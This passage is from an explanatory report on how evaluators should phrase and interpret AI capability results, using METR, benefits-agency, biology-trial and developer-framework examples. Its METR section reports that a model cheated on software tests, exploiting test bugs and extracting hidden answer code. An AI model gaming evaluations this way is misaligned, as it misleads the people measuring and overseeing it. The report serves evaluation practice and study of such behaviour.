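Numbers can also mislead when an author has to choose between several. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks and estimated its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

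METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
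|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it followed the rules, since it wasn't observed trying the tasks that way. Counting cheating as success treats finding a hidden answer as equivalent to doing the work, but an employer's unsolved problem has no hidden answer to find. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

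An author could report the result in one sentence in at least three ways.

> GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours.

Reported alone, the 11.3-hour figure makes GPT-5.6 look like an ordinary new release. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A regulator would see no new reason to object, and a software company would see a competitive product. Neither would learn that the model cheated. Adding "95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours" would help, but that interval covers only the uncertainty under one scoring rule, not the uncertainty about which rule to use.

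> GPT-5.6 Sol can complete software tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks.

Transformer converted 270 hours to seven weeks, and its article presents that figure with the other estimates and METR's warning. Without that context, the sentence suggests a huge advance. It could persuade a regulator to block the model or a company to replace its programmers, but METR's evidence supports neither decision. The word "can" also obscures the 50% success rate, and "weeks" may be more vivid than "hours".

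> METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because its estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating.

This version is the best of the three because it doesn't support a decision for or against deployment, and it tells readers to look for other evidence. But some readers may take "could not measure" to mean that the model is too powerful to measure. METR prevented that misreading by adding its own judgement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks. It didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research. An author with room for another sentence should include this conclusion and the evidence for it.

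Knowing that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated may be more useful to a buyer than any of the figures in hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* leads with the cheating. A company that wants a coding assistant has reason to ask how closely its staff would need to supervise a model that breaks rules in a test. But METR warns that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so the company shouldn't expect the same rate in its own work.

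### What "outperforms" leaves out

A time horizon also compares the model with people, because it is measured in human working time. Suppose a programmer who is new to a piece of software needs 11 hours for a repair and the person who maintains it needs 3. The model performs the same in both cases, but its time horizon is longer if newcomers supply the times. A company whose programmers know the software well would then overestimate how much of their work the model could do.

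"Outperforms" leaves out the conditions people worked under and often the size of the difference. "The model outperforms caseworkers" would be true whether the model made 1 fewer mistake or 99 fewer. If the caseworkers had eleven minutes per file because that is all the agency allows, the comparison is fair to the agency's current practice, but it doesn't show that the model is better at judging claims.

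An average can hide good performers. Suppose ten caseworkers decided 100 claims each. Four of them got 96 right each and six got 86 right each, for an average of 90%. The model's 92% beats the average and six of the caseworkers, but not the other four. If their claims were equally hard, the agency might do better to learn what those four do differently, or to send them the difficult cases.

The two totals don't even establish how secure the model's lead is. That depends on how often the model and the caseworkers made mistakes on the same claims. Here are two possibilities, both consistent with 920 and 900 correct decisions:

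| | Fewer shared mistakes | More shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 850 | 870 |
| Only the model correct | 70 | 50 |
| Only the caseworker correct | 50 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 50 |
| Model's lead, in percentage points (95% interval) | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.1) | 2.0 (0.3 to 3.7) |

The standard error of the lead is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*, where *b* is the number of claims that only the model got right, *c* is the number that only the caseworker got right and *n* is the total number of claims. When the model and caseworker share fewer mistakes, the interval around the lead includes zero, so the evaluator shouldn't write "outperforms" without warning that the lead could be due to chance.

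The same table can also help the agency choose how to deploy the model. In the case with fewer shared mistakes, caseworkers were right about 50 of the model's 80 errors, so their review could catch more errors than if they were right about only 30. An evaluator who reports only that the model outperformed the caseworkers gives the agency a reason to replace them and leaves out the numbers that might favour keeping them as reviewers.

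A fuller sentence would be "The model decided 920 of the 1,000 claims correctly, and caseworkers with about eleven minutes per file decided 900 correctly." Readers could then judge whether a difference of 20 claims matters and whether the comparison was fair to the caseworkers.

### Rules of choice

The experiments support some of these rules much better than others. The strength ratings below apply to the rules' effect on readers' deployment recommendations, and nobody has measured that effect directly.

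| Rule | Main support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Give a number, if there is one, before any probability word | Migraine advice, side-effect estimates and the policymakers' guesses | Moderate, with consistent results from several fields |
| Leave out "high", "low" and "only" unless the report states the standard | Olchowska-Kotala's experiments on expected decisions | Moderate, but only from medicine |
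| If words are necessary, describe the chance from both sides | Directionality experiments and Teigen's advice | Good for the problem, weak for the remedy |
| Give the counts of successes and failures together | Older framing experiments, against Sánchez Olszewski's null result | Weak to moderate |
| If the scoring rule changes the answer, report each answer and whether any is reliable | METR's GPT-5.6 Sol result | A sound inference from one case, with no test on readers |
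| Replace "outperforms" with both results and the people's working conditions | The arithmetic of the comparison | Sound reasoning, with no test on readers |

The weaker rules are still worth following because they take little effort. "920 correct and 80 wrong" is three words longer than "92% correct", and it does no harm if the framing turns out not to matter. Reporting every scoring rule takes more space, so an author should do it when the choice of rule could change a decision, as it could for GPT-5.6 Sol, and leave small differences to an appendix.

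## State the limits and keep any recommendation separate

Even when a finding names the model, the claims and the counts, managers still have to work out what the test left unanswered and whether the evaluator is advising them. An evaluator can help with four devices:

- a note on what the test cannot show
- a list of uses that the results do and do not support
- a non-recommendation statement, in which the evaluator declines to advise for or against deployment
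- a separate section for recommendations, with the reasons for them and the name of whoever makes them

Nobody appears to have tested any of these on readers of a capability report. The closest experiments used abstracts of social science papers, descriptions of government services, and AI tools that help people with one decision at a time.

### A note on what the test cannot show

For the benefits model, the note could read:

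> We compared the model's decisions on past claims with an answer key. This test cannot show how often the model would be right under next year's rules, whether caseworkers would notice its mistakes, or what happens to people whose claims it wrongly refuses.

In August 2026, Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published an experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* that tested a similar note. They studied papers based on cross-sectional data, which are collected at a single point in time and cannot on their own establish that one thing causes another. Yet they found causal language in 46% of nearly 200,000 articles, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (2026).

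Silicon Canals, a technology news site, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 1,105 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each of them one of 28 real abstracts. One group read the original, with its causal wording. A second read a version that described the same results only as associations. A third read the original with a short note explaining that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish causality by itself. A fourth read the original, the note and feedback, labelled as coming from an AI, that pointed out the problems of interpretation. Everyone then summarised the study in their own words.

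| Version of the abstract | Readers | Summaries with a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 216 | 71.3% |
| Original with note | 229 | 64.2% |
| Original with note and AI feedback | 202 | 59.4% |
| Rewritten as an association | 240 | 49.6% |

When the researchers asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence, all three changes made readers agree less. The note had an estimated effect of −0.4 and the rewrite −0.3, which the researchers call medium-sized. But on average readers still leaned towards agreeing, including those who had just read that the study could not establish causality.

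The note reduced the share of summaries that made a causal claim by about 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the group sizes, runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 2, so the note may have helped somewhat. Rewriting the abstract reduced the share by about 22 points, but half of the people who read the rewritten version still made a causal claim that the abstract didn't contain.

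The researchers also asked participants whether changing one factor would change the other, which is closer to a belief someone might act on. None of the three changes made a significant difference to their answers. But reading an abstract had hardly moved this belief, compared with another 218 people who answered before reading anything, so a note had little to correct. Silicon Canals reports no question about whether anyone should act on a finding, so the experiment can't show whether a note would change support for deployment.

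The results still give the evaluator a reason to correct the wording of the finding before adding a note about its limits. Suppose the summary reads "AI is better than caseworkers at deciding benefit claims", and a note below it explains that the evaluator tested one model on past claims. A manager might agree, if asked, that the evidence is limited, but still tell the board that AI is better than their caseworkers.

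Vague wording can also make evidence look better than it is. In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, psychology researchers rated abstracts, some of which used the word "predict", which can mean either "cause" or just "help to forecast". According to the paper's subtitle, such ambiguous language "can increase perceived study quality and policy relevance". The evidence that it changed support for the abstract's conclusion is weaker, because the effect was significant among participants from only one of three recruiting sources. Many participants also failed a check on how they understood the wording.

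A limit needs to be specific. "Results may not generalise to all settings" could appear in any report, and it may make the evaluator seem careful without helping the agency. A manager who reads "We did not test emergency payments" knows which claims to keep away from the model until somebody has tested it on them.

Readers with firm opinions may ignore careful wording altogether. *Republicans much more likely to think Tylenol in pregnancy is tied to autism* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which pollsters asked Americans if Tylenol "causes" autism, "increases the risk" of it or is "linked" to it. The choice of wording made little difference to the answers, and political party mattered far more. A poll question is different from a report, but a board member who has already decided that AI will ruin or save the agency probably won't change his mind because of a sentence about sampling.

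### A limit is different from a warning

An evaluator may want to add the general risks of AI to the note. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) show in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that such material can have a large effect. Their experiment is unusually close to the benefits example because it described the approval of welfare benefits, along with tax administration and bail risk assessment.

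They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, each of whom read one description of each service. The researchers chose at random which of five versions a person saw. One described the work as human staff do it now, and another described how AI could do it and what the benefits would be. The remaining three gave the same benefits and added a paragraph about a risk:

- the government could become dependent on AI and lose its own expertise
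- people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions properly
- the AI's way of reaching decisions would be opaque, and it might threaten people's privacy

Compared with the human-run service, the description of AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions, from an average of 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. When the description included a risk, trust fell below its level for the human-run service, and the sense of losing control rose to about 5.4.

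The researchers also asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about as much as it does now. After reading about any one of the three risks, 65.6% to 70.5% of people wanted less. This question measures support for action, which the causal-wording experiment seems not to have measured, but it covers the state's use of AI in general, not one system.

These percentages don't isolate the effect of the added paragraph, because Wuttke and colleagues compared every version with the human-run service. Judging by the averages, the paragraph about a risk raised the sense of losing control by roughly 0.9 points, from about 4.5 with the benefits alone. Participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, whereas a manager can skip a paragraph in an evaluation report. The descriptions also contained no test results to weigh against the risks.

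People who changed their minds had learned of a possible harm, and that is a reasonable basis for wanting less AI. It makes the paragraph different from a statement of limits. Compare these two sentences about the benefits model:

> We did not test whether claimants can challenge the model's decisions.

> Claimants may be unable to challenge the model's decisions.

The sentence about what the evaluator did not test identifies a gap that the agency could fill. The warning gives the agency a reason not to deploy, and readers may assume the evaluator found evidence for it. An evaluator who pastes the same warning into every report will also make good and bad systems look equally risky.

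An evaluator who knows about a serious risk that falls outside the test should still report it, together with the evidence for it. For example, if the law entitles claimants to a reason for every refusal, and the model gave none for 12 of its 60 wrongful refusals, the agency needs to know both facts, which are much more useful than a general paragraph about opacity.

### A list of supported and unsupported uses

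Managers may find it hard to turn a list of limits into a judgement about their own plans. The evaluator can help by listing the uses the agency is likely to have in mind.

| These results support | These results alone do not support |
|---|---|
| Comparing Model A's accuracy with that of the caseworkers who decided the same claims | Choosing between Model A and Model B |
| Looking more closely at why the model wrongly refuses claims | Predicting its error rate after next year's rule change |
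| Planning a trial in which caseworkers check every refusal | Letting the model refuse claims without a check |

The word "alone" matters because the agency may have other evidence. If it has already tested Model B on the same 1,000 claims, it can compare the two models, and the evaluator shouldn't suggest otherwise.

The list can't cover every use. If it omits emergency payments, an official may conclude that the evaluator forgot them or that the model is fine for them. The evaluator can add a closing line inviting readers to get in touch about any use that isn't listed. The evaluator should also keep the list short, since an official faced with thirty unsupported uses may stop reading before he finds his own.

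To write a good list, the evaluator needs records of what the test was for and how it was run. The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues give a place for many of these records. The researchers reviewed 52 papers about good evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations from them, and grouped the results into five parts:

| Part of the framework | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Design | The goal of the test, the ability it should measure, evidence of validity |
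| Before execution | The scoring method, checks for contamination and gaming |
| Execution | Logs of each run, any changes made during testing |
| Lifecycle | Access to the data, later use and maintenance |
| Reporting and publication | Transparency, information that others need to repeat the test |

The design records help most with the list of uses. If the evaluator wrote down at the start that the test measures agreement with senior caseworkers on ordinary claims, it is easy to see that the results don't cover fraud investigations.

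Public reports rarely contain this much. Reuel and colleagues checked benchmarks against the documentation fields they had put into practice and found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation. Of the results they examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, the developers' reports filled in none of these basic fields and the outside reports filled in 16.6%. Readers of such reports don't know enough about the test to check an author's list of supported uses.

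Evaluation Cards also have separate views for researchers and policy readers, based partly on interviews with engineers, evaluators and policy staff about what they needed. Separate views make sense for the benefits test too, because an engineer repeating it needs the prompt and software settings, while the official who runs the benefits service needs to know whether it covered appeals. Evaluators can publish a partly completed card, which makes adoption easier but means a report with a card may still be incomplete. Reuel and colleagues audited what evaluators publish, so their figures don't show whether cards help officials make better decisions.

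The international network of evaluators does not cover interpretation in its guidance on automated tests, so authors have to write the list themselves. INESIA's advice to settle the decision before testing helps, because an evaluator who has asked the agency what it might do with the results already has a first draft of the list.

### Declining to recommend

A non-recommendation statement for the benefits test could read:

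> We do not advise for or against using Model A to decide benefit claims. That decision also depends on how much harm wrongful refusals cause, what alternatives the agency has and what the law allows, none of which we assessed.

Managers will probably skip "Nothing in this report constitutes a recommendation" because it looks like something a lawyer added. They can learn what they still have to find out from a longer version that explains why the report makes no recommendation. Even that won't be enough if the rest of the report argues for deployment. If the title is "Model A beats caseworkers", many readers will take that as the evaluator's real opinion.

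Leaving out a recommendation could make readers think harder about the evidence, or it could leave them without help they needed. Researchers have studied this with AI tools that help people make individual decisions. In 2023 Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed that such tools offer evidence for and against each option instead of telling people what to choose, an approach he called "evaluative AI".

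*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on house prices. Participants saw six features of a house, such as its age and location, and judged how likely it was to have a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw only the evidence. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction.

People who saw evidence about all three prices made more accurate decisions than either of the other groups. They were less likely than people who saw a prediction to make a mistake when the AI was wrong, though slightly more likely to go against the AI when it was right. The experiment didn't include a group that worked without help, so it shows that balanced evidence can be better than a recommendation but not that it is better than no help.

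In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) added that missing group and got a less encouraging result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each individual, such as age, education and health, and earned a larger bonus for more accurate estimates.

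He scored the estimates with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the estimated probability and *o* is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Participants | Average Brier score | Average seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
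| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.154), so the order in the table could be due to chance. Kornowicz chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so the study could have missed a smaller one. The differences in time were clearer. People who received evidence spent 10 to 16 seconds longer on each estimate than people who didn't, but were not detectably more accurate.

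In the group that had to click to see the evidence, only 62.6% opened both the supporting and the opposing evidence for all four individuals. Withholding the recommendation also didn't make people rely more on their own judgement of the facts. When participants explained their decisions, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, compared with 1.7 for those who saw only evidence and 2.0 for those who saw only a recommendation.

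The two experiments may disagree for several reasons. Le and colleagues showed participants six facts, while Kornowicz showed his 20. The AI that Kornowicz used was also only a little more accurate than his unaided participants (0.178 against 0.200, where lower is better), so even perfect use of its advice would not have helped much. Neither experiment gives a strong reason to expect that an agency will decide better if an evaluator withholds a recommendation.

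A better argument for not making a recommendation is that the evaluator may not know the right decision. In the experiments, the AI predicted house prices and people's incomes, which had correct answers, but whether to deploy the benefits model depends on how much worse the agency considers a wrongful refusal than a wrongful approval. An evaluator who recommends the model to every agency will give some of them bad advice, even if every number in the report is correct.

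In the clicking results, more than a third of people paid for accuracy didn't always open the evidence when it took a click. The evaluator should therefore put the number of wrongful refusals next to the sentence where they decline to make a recommendation, rather than in an appendix.

### Give the recommendation its own section

Authors who describe their results carefully can still slip advice into the conclusion. In *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021) examined the abstracts of all 60 papers published in the medical journal *The BMJ* in 2018 that had followed people over time to see how an exposure was related to an outcome. These studies were observational, meaning the researchers hadn't decided who was exposed.

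The causal language was inconsistent in 12 of the 60 abstracts (20%). Nine of these had an objective about an association and a conclusion about a cause, and three had the reverse. Some authors recommended action without ever claiming a cause. One abstract set out to study an "association" and ended by suggesting that "systematically addressing" a factor could be an important public health strategy. Another encouraged revising guidelines. Olarte Parra and colleagues don't report how many abstracts did this, and one journal in one year can't show how common it is elsewhere.

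Such a recommendation depends on a causal claim, even though the author has avoided stating it. Addressing a risk factor will prevent disease only if the factor helps cause it. Olarte Parra and colleagues therefore don't think removing causal words solves the problem. They want authors to admit that they are interested in a cause and to discuss what would have to be true for their data to show it.

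The same thing could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose offices using the model make fewer mistakes than offices that don't. An evaluator could report this as an association and then write, "Other offices should consider adopting the model." But the offices that adopted it may have had more experienced staff. The evaluator is assuming that the model reduced the mistakes, without saying so in the recommendation.

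Editors may not catch the problem. Of the 12 inconsistent abstracts, 11 were already inconsistent when submitted and remained so after peer review. If the recommendation has its own section, a reviewer can check which finding supports each piece of advice.

Medicine has made this separation routine. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, tells its authors to interpret the evidence for people who make decisions but not to recommend what they should do. The reason is that the right choice can depend on local costs, on other available treatments and on what patients care about, and the authors of an international review can't know all of these. Authors who want to go further can describe which choices would suit people with different values. For the benefits test, this could read:

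> An agency that considers wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals equally harmful would have a reason to prefer Model A to its caseworkers, but one that considers wrongful refusals twice as harmful would have a reason to prefer the caseworkers.

Someone still has to decide, and in medicine that is often a panel that writes guidelines for doctors. Many panels use GRADE, a system for rating evidence and making recommendations. Its evidence-to-decision framework lists questions that the panel answers in writing before it recommends anything. Here are the main questions, adapted to the benefits agency.

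| Question | At the benefits agency | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How large are the benefits and harms? | 80 mistakes instead of 100, but 60 wrongful refusals instead of 30 | The evaluator |
| How certain is the evidence? | One test on past claims, with the model working alone | The evaluator |
| How much do people value each outcome? | How much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful approval | Claimants and the agency |
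| What resources does it need, and is it worth them? | Licence fees and caseworkers' time | The agency's finance staff |
| Is it fair to different groups? | Whether people with incomplete files get most of the wrongful refusals | The evaluator, if the test recorded this |
| Will people accept it? | Whether claimants and caseworkers object | The agency, by asking them |
| Is it feasible? | Whether the model works with the agency's software | The agency, with a pilot |

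The list has no separate question about legal authority, so the agency should add one.

GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. A panel rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. It makes a strong recommendation if it believes nearly all well-informed people would choose the same thing, and a conditional one if the choice depends on their circumstances or values. High certainty and strong recommendations often go together, but not always. For example, the agency could be quite sure that the model wrongly refuses 6% of the claims it decides and still make only a conditional recommendation, because its officials disagree about how much a wrongful refusal matters.

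A recommendations section for the benefits test could read:

> The agency's benefits board recommends a trial in which Model A approves claims and caseworkers review every refusal. The board considers a wrongful refusal ten times as harmful as a wrongful approval. With that weighting, the arrangement does less harm than caseworkers alone if the reviewing caseworkers correct at least 26 of the model's 60 wrongful refusals per 1,000 claims and make no new mistakes, but nobody has tested whether they would.

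Readers can now see who is giving the advice, which value judgement it depends on and what could prove it wrong. The 26 comes from the test results and the board's ratio of 10 to 1. Each corrected refusal removes 10 units of harm, so 25 corrections would cut the model's total from 620 to 370, equal to the caseworkers' total, and a 26th would bring it below theirs. A board member who thinks the ratio should be 3 to 1 can redo the calculation without disputing the evaluator's results.

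Developers who must publish their case for release alongside their test results can put the case under its own heading and name the people who made the decision. This lets a regulator accept the measurements and reject the argument, though the conflict of interest remains.

The practice in medicine shows that professionals can work this way on a large scale, but it doesn't show that the same separation would lead to better decisions about AI. The separation also has a drawback for a small agency, which has no guideline panel. Its managers may have asked for an evaluation because they wanted an expert to tell them what to do. If the evaluator declines and nobody else takes on the job, their only advice may come from the vendor. In that case, an evaluator who knows the agency well should offer to help write the recommendations section, with the agency supplying the value judgements and putting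 its own name to them.

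## Set out decision rules and explicit advice

A decision rule sets out, before testing, which result leads to which action. Readers then don't have to guess how the finding bears on the decision, and they can object to the rule if they think it is wrong. If the benefits board waited until after its trial to decide what the results meant for Model A, members who already liked or disliked the model could argue for whatever standard suited them once they had seen the results.

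A rule still depends on premises about transfer, harm, alternatives and authority, but the board has to agree on them before anyone knows whom the result will favour. No published experiment appears to have compared how readers act on capability reports with and without a rule, so the case for writing one rests on reasoning and examples from AI companies.

### The five parts of a rule

A usable rule names the measure, the cut-off, the burden of proof, the action and the person or body that decides. The board's trial lets Model A approve claims and sends every refusal to a caseworker. A rule for it could look like this:

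| Part | The board's rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of Model A's wrongful refusals that caseworkers correct, according to an audit after three months |
| Cut-off | 25 in 60 |
| Burden of proof | The trial has to show that the share is above the cut-off, with the whole 95% confidence interval above it |
| Action | If the trial shows this, extend the arrangement for a year; if not, return all claims to caseworkers |
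| Who decides | The benefits board, which has the legal power to end or extend the trial |

The cut-off is the break-even point under the board's 10-to-1 weighting, where the arrangement does exactly as much harm as caseworkers alone.

The burden of proof is easy to leave out, because a rule such as "extend the trial if caseworkers correct more than 25 in 60" looks complete without it. Suppose the audit finds that caseworkers corrected 30 of 60 wrongful refusals. The correction rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 62%, which includes the cut-off of 41.7%. The board's decision then depends on whether supporters of an extension must show that the true rate is above the cut-off, or opponents must show that it is not.

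| Burden of proof | Corrections needed to extend | Decision after 30 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate has to be above the cut-off | 26 | Extend |
| The trial has to show that the arrangement is better than caseworkers alone | 33 | Stop |
| The trial has to avoid showing that it is worse | 18 | Extend |

All three are defensible. A board that worries most about families without rent money would ask for 33 corrections, and one with a long queue of unpaid claims might accept 18.

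### How developers tie results to actions

Several large AI developers have published frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards or limits on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It aims to prevent severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These are its two thresholds for cyber capability, slightly shortened:

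| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Put High-standard security controls in place, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

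An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The framework is clear about the action and who decides, but looser about the measure and the cut-off. "Many" critical systems could mean five or five hundred, and the threshold has no test score attached. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the phrase doesn't specify how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says that for safeguards against misuse it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

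A company can also change the action attached to a result. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The 2025 revision of its framework let it consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable protections, and a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A report that calls a model "high risk" therefore needs to name the framework version, or a reader who remembers the old promise will think the company has broken it.

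Like OpenAI, other AI companies often leave themselves discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and often it wasn't clear who had the final decision.

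Those scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, and the criteria build on an approach that one of the researchers helped propose. Low scores may also be normal in a young field. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, so clearer commitments already seem possible.

Vague rules are also hard for regulators to enforce, because a promise to pause "as appropriate" is very hard to break. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice.

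Stelling and colleagues want companies to set a required level of protection for each level of risk, and to pause if they can't provide that protection. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, show how a rule with two measures might work. They tested four models on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. They set cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance with the dangerous requests.

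| Model | Accuracy | Dangerous requests it complied with | Conclusion under these cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Appears safe to offer as a controlled online service, if nobody can steal the model itself |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | May be safe even with broader access |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | May be safe even with broader access |

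GPT-4o and o1 are about equally accurate on chemistry questions, so a rule based only on accuracy would have treated them alike. Bowen and colleagues stress that their cut-offs are arbitrary. If they had set the accuracy cut-off at 50%, the same answers would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the more restricted group with o1. A report that gives the conclusion should therefore also explain the choice of cut-off.

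### One biology trial, two decisions

A randomized trial of laboratory work shows how much the burden of proof can matter when the danger is serious. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

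The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for finishing the whole sequence happens to end at the same number.

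An author could truthfully summarise the trial in either of these sentences:

> The trial showed no significant uplift from language models.

> The trial did not rule out that language models more than double a novice's chance of success.

The first sounds like a reason to release a model and the second like a reason to hold it back, but under some decision rules each would lead to a different action.

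| Rule | Does the trial meet the condition? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards only if a trial shows uplift | No, because both intervals include 1 | Release without extra safeguards |
| Leave out safeguards only if a trial rules out uplift above 2 times | No, because both intervals extend past 2 | Add safeguards |
| Leave out safeguards only if a trial rules out uplift above 3 times | Yes, because both intervals end below 3 | Release without extra safeguards |

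"No significant uplift" is especially weak evidence here because the trial was too small for such hard tasks. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish. At the lower completion rate they actually saw, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The right burden of proof depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that uplift is above the level of concern, *L* the expected harm from leaving out safeguards that were needed, and *c* the cost of adding safeguards that weren't. Adding them is the better choice when

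*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

A 1% chance of dangerous uplift is enough to justify safeguards if *L* is 99 times *c*, but the chance has to exceed 50% if *L* and *c* are equal.

The pooled result allows a rough estimate of *p*. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that uplift on a typical task is above 2 times is about 13%. The same assumption gives an 85% chance of any uplift, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report. At 13%, safeguards would be worth adding if *L* is more than about 7 times *c*. Someone thinking of a deadly virus may put the ratio of *L* to *c* far higher, but *L* also depends on how many people would try to make one and what else would stop them.

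A rule that only mentioned "significant uplift on any task" would also let an author reach either answer by choosing which participants to count. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). Among all participants, the difference was not quite significant (*P* = 0.059).

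Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They simplified some tasks, left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and tested models that newer ones have since replaced. A regulator considering a 2026 model shouldn't use the 13% in its own calculation.

### "Cannot rule out" in OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI put the burden of proof on safety, at least in its wording, when it assessed the cyber capability of GPT-6 Astra. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The wording changed quickly over OpenAI's later posts, which were *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release.

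| Date in 2026 | On the Critical threshold | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and monitored the rest |
| 18 August | "May meet" | Gave this as one reason for pacing the development of its models |
| 1 September | "Meets" | Planned a release, with the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a group of testers |
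| 3 September | First model to "reach" it | Released Astra |

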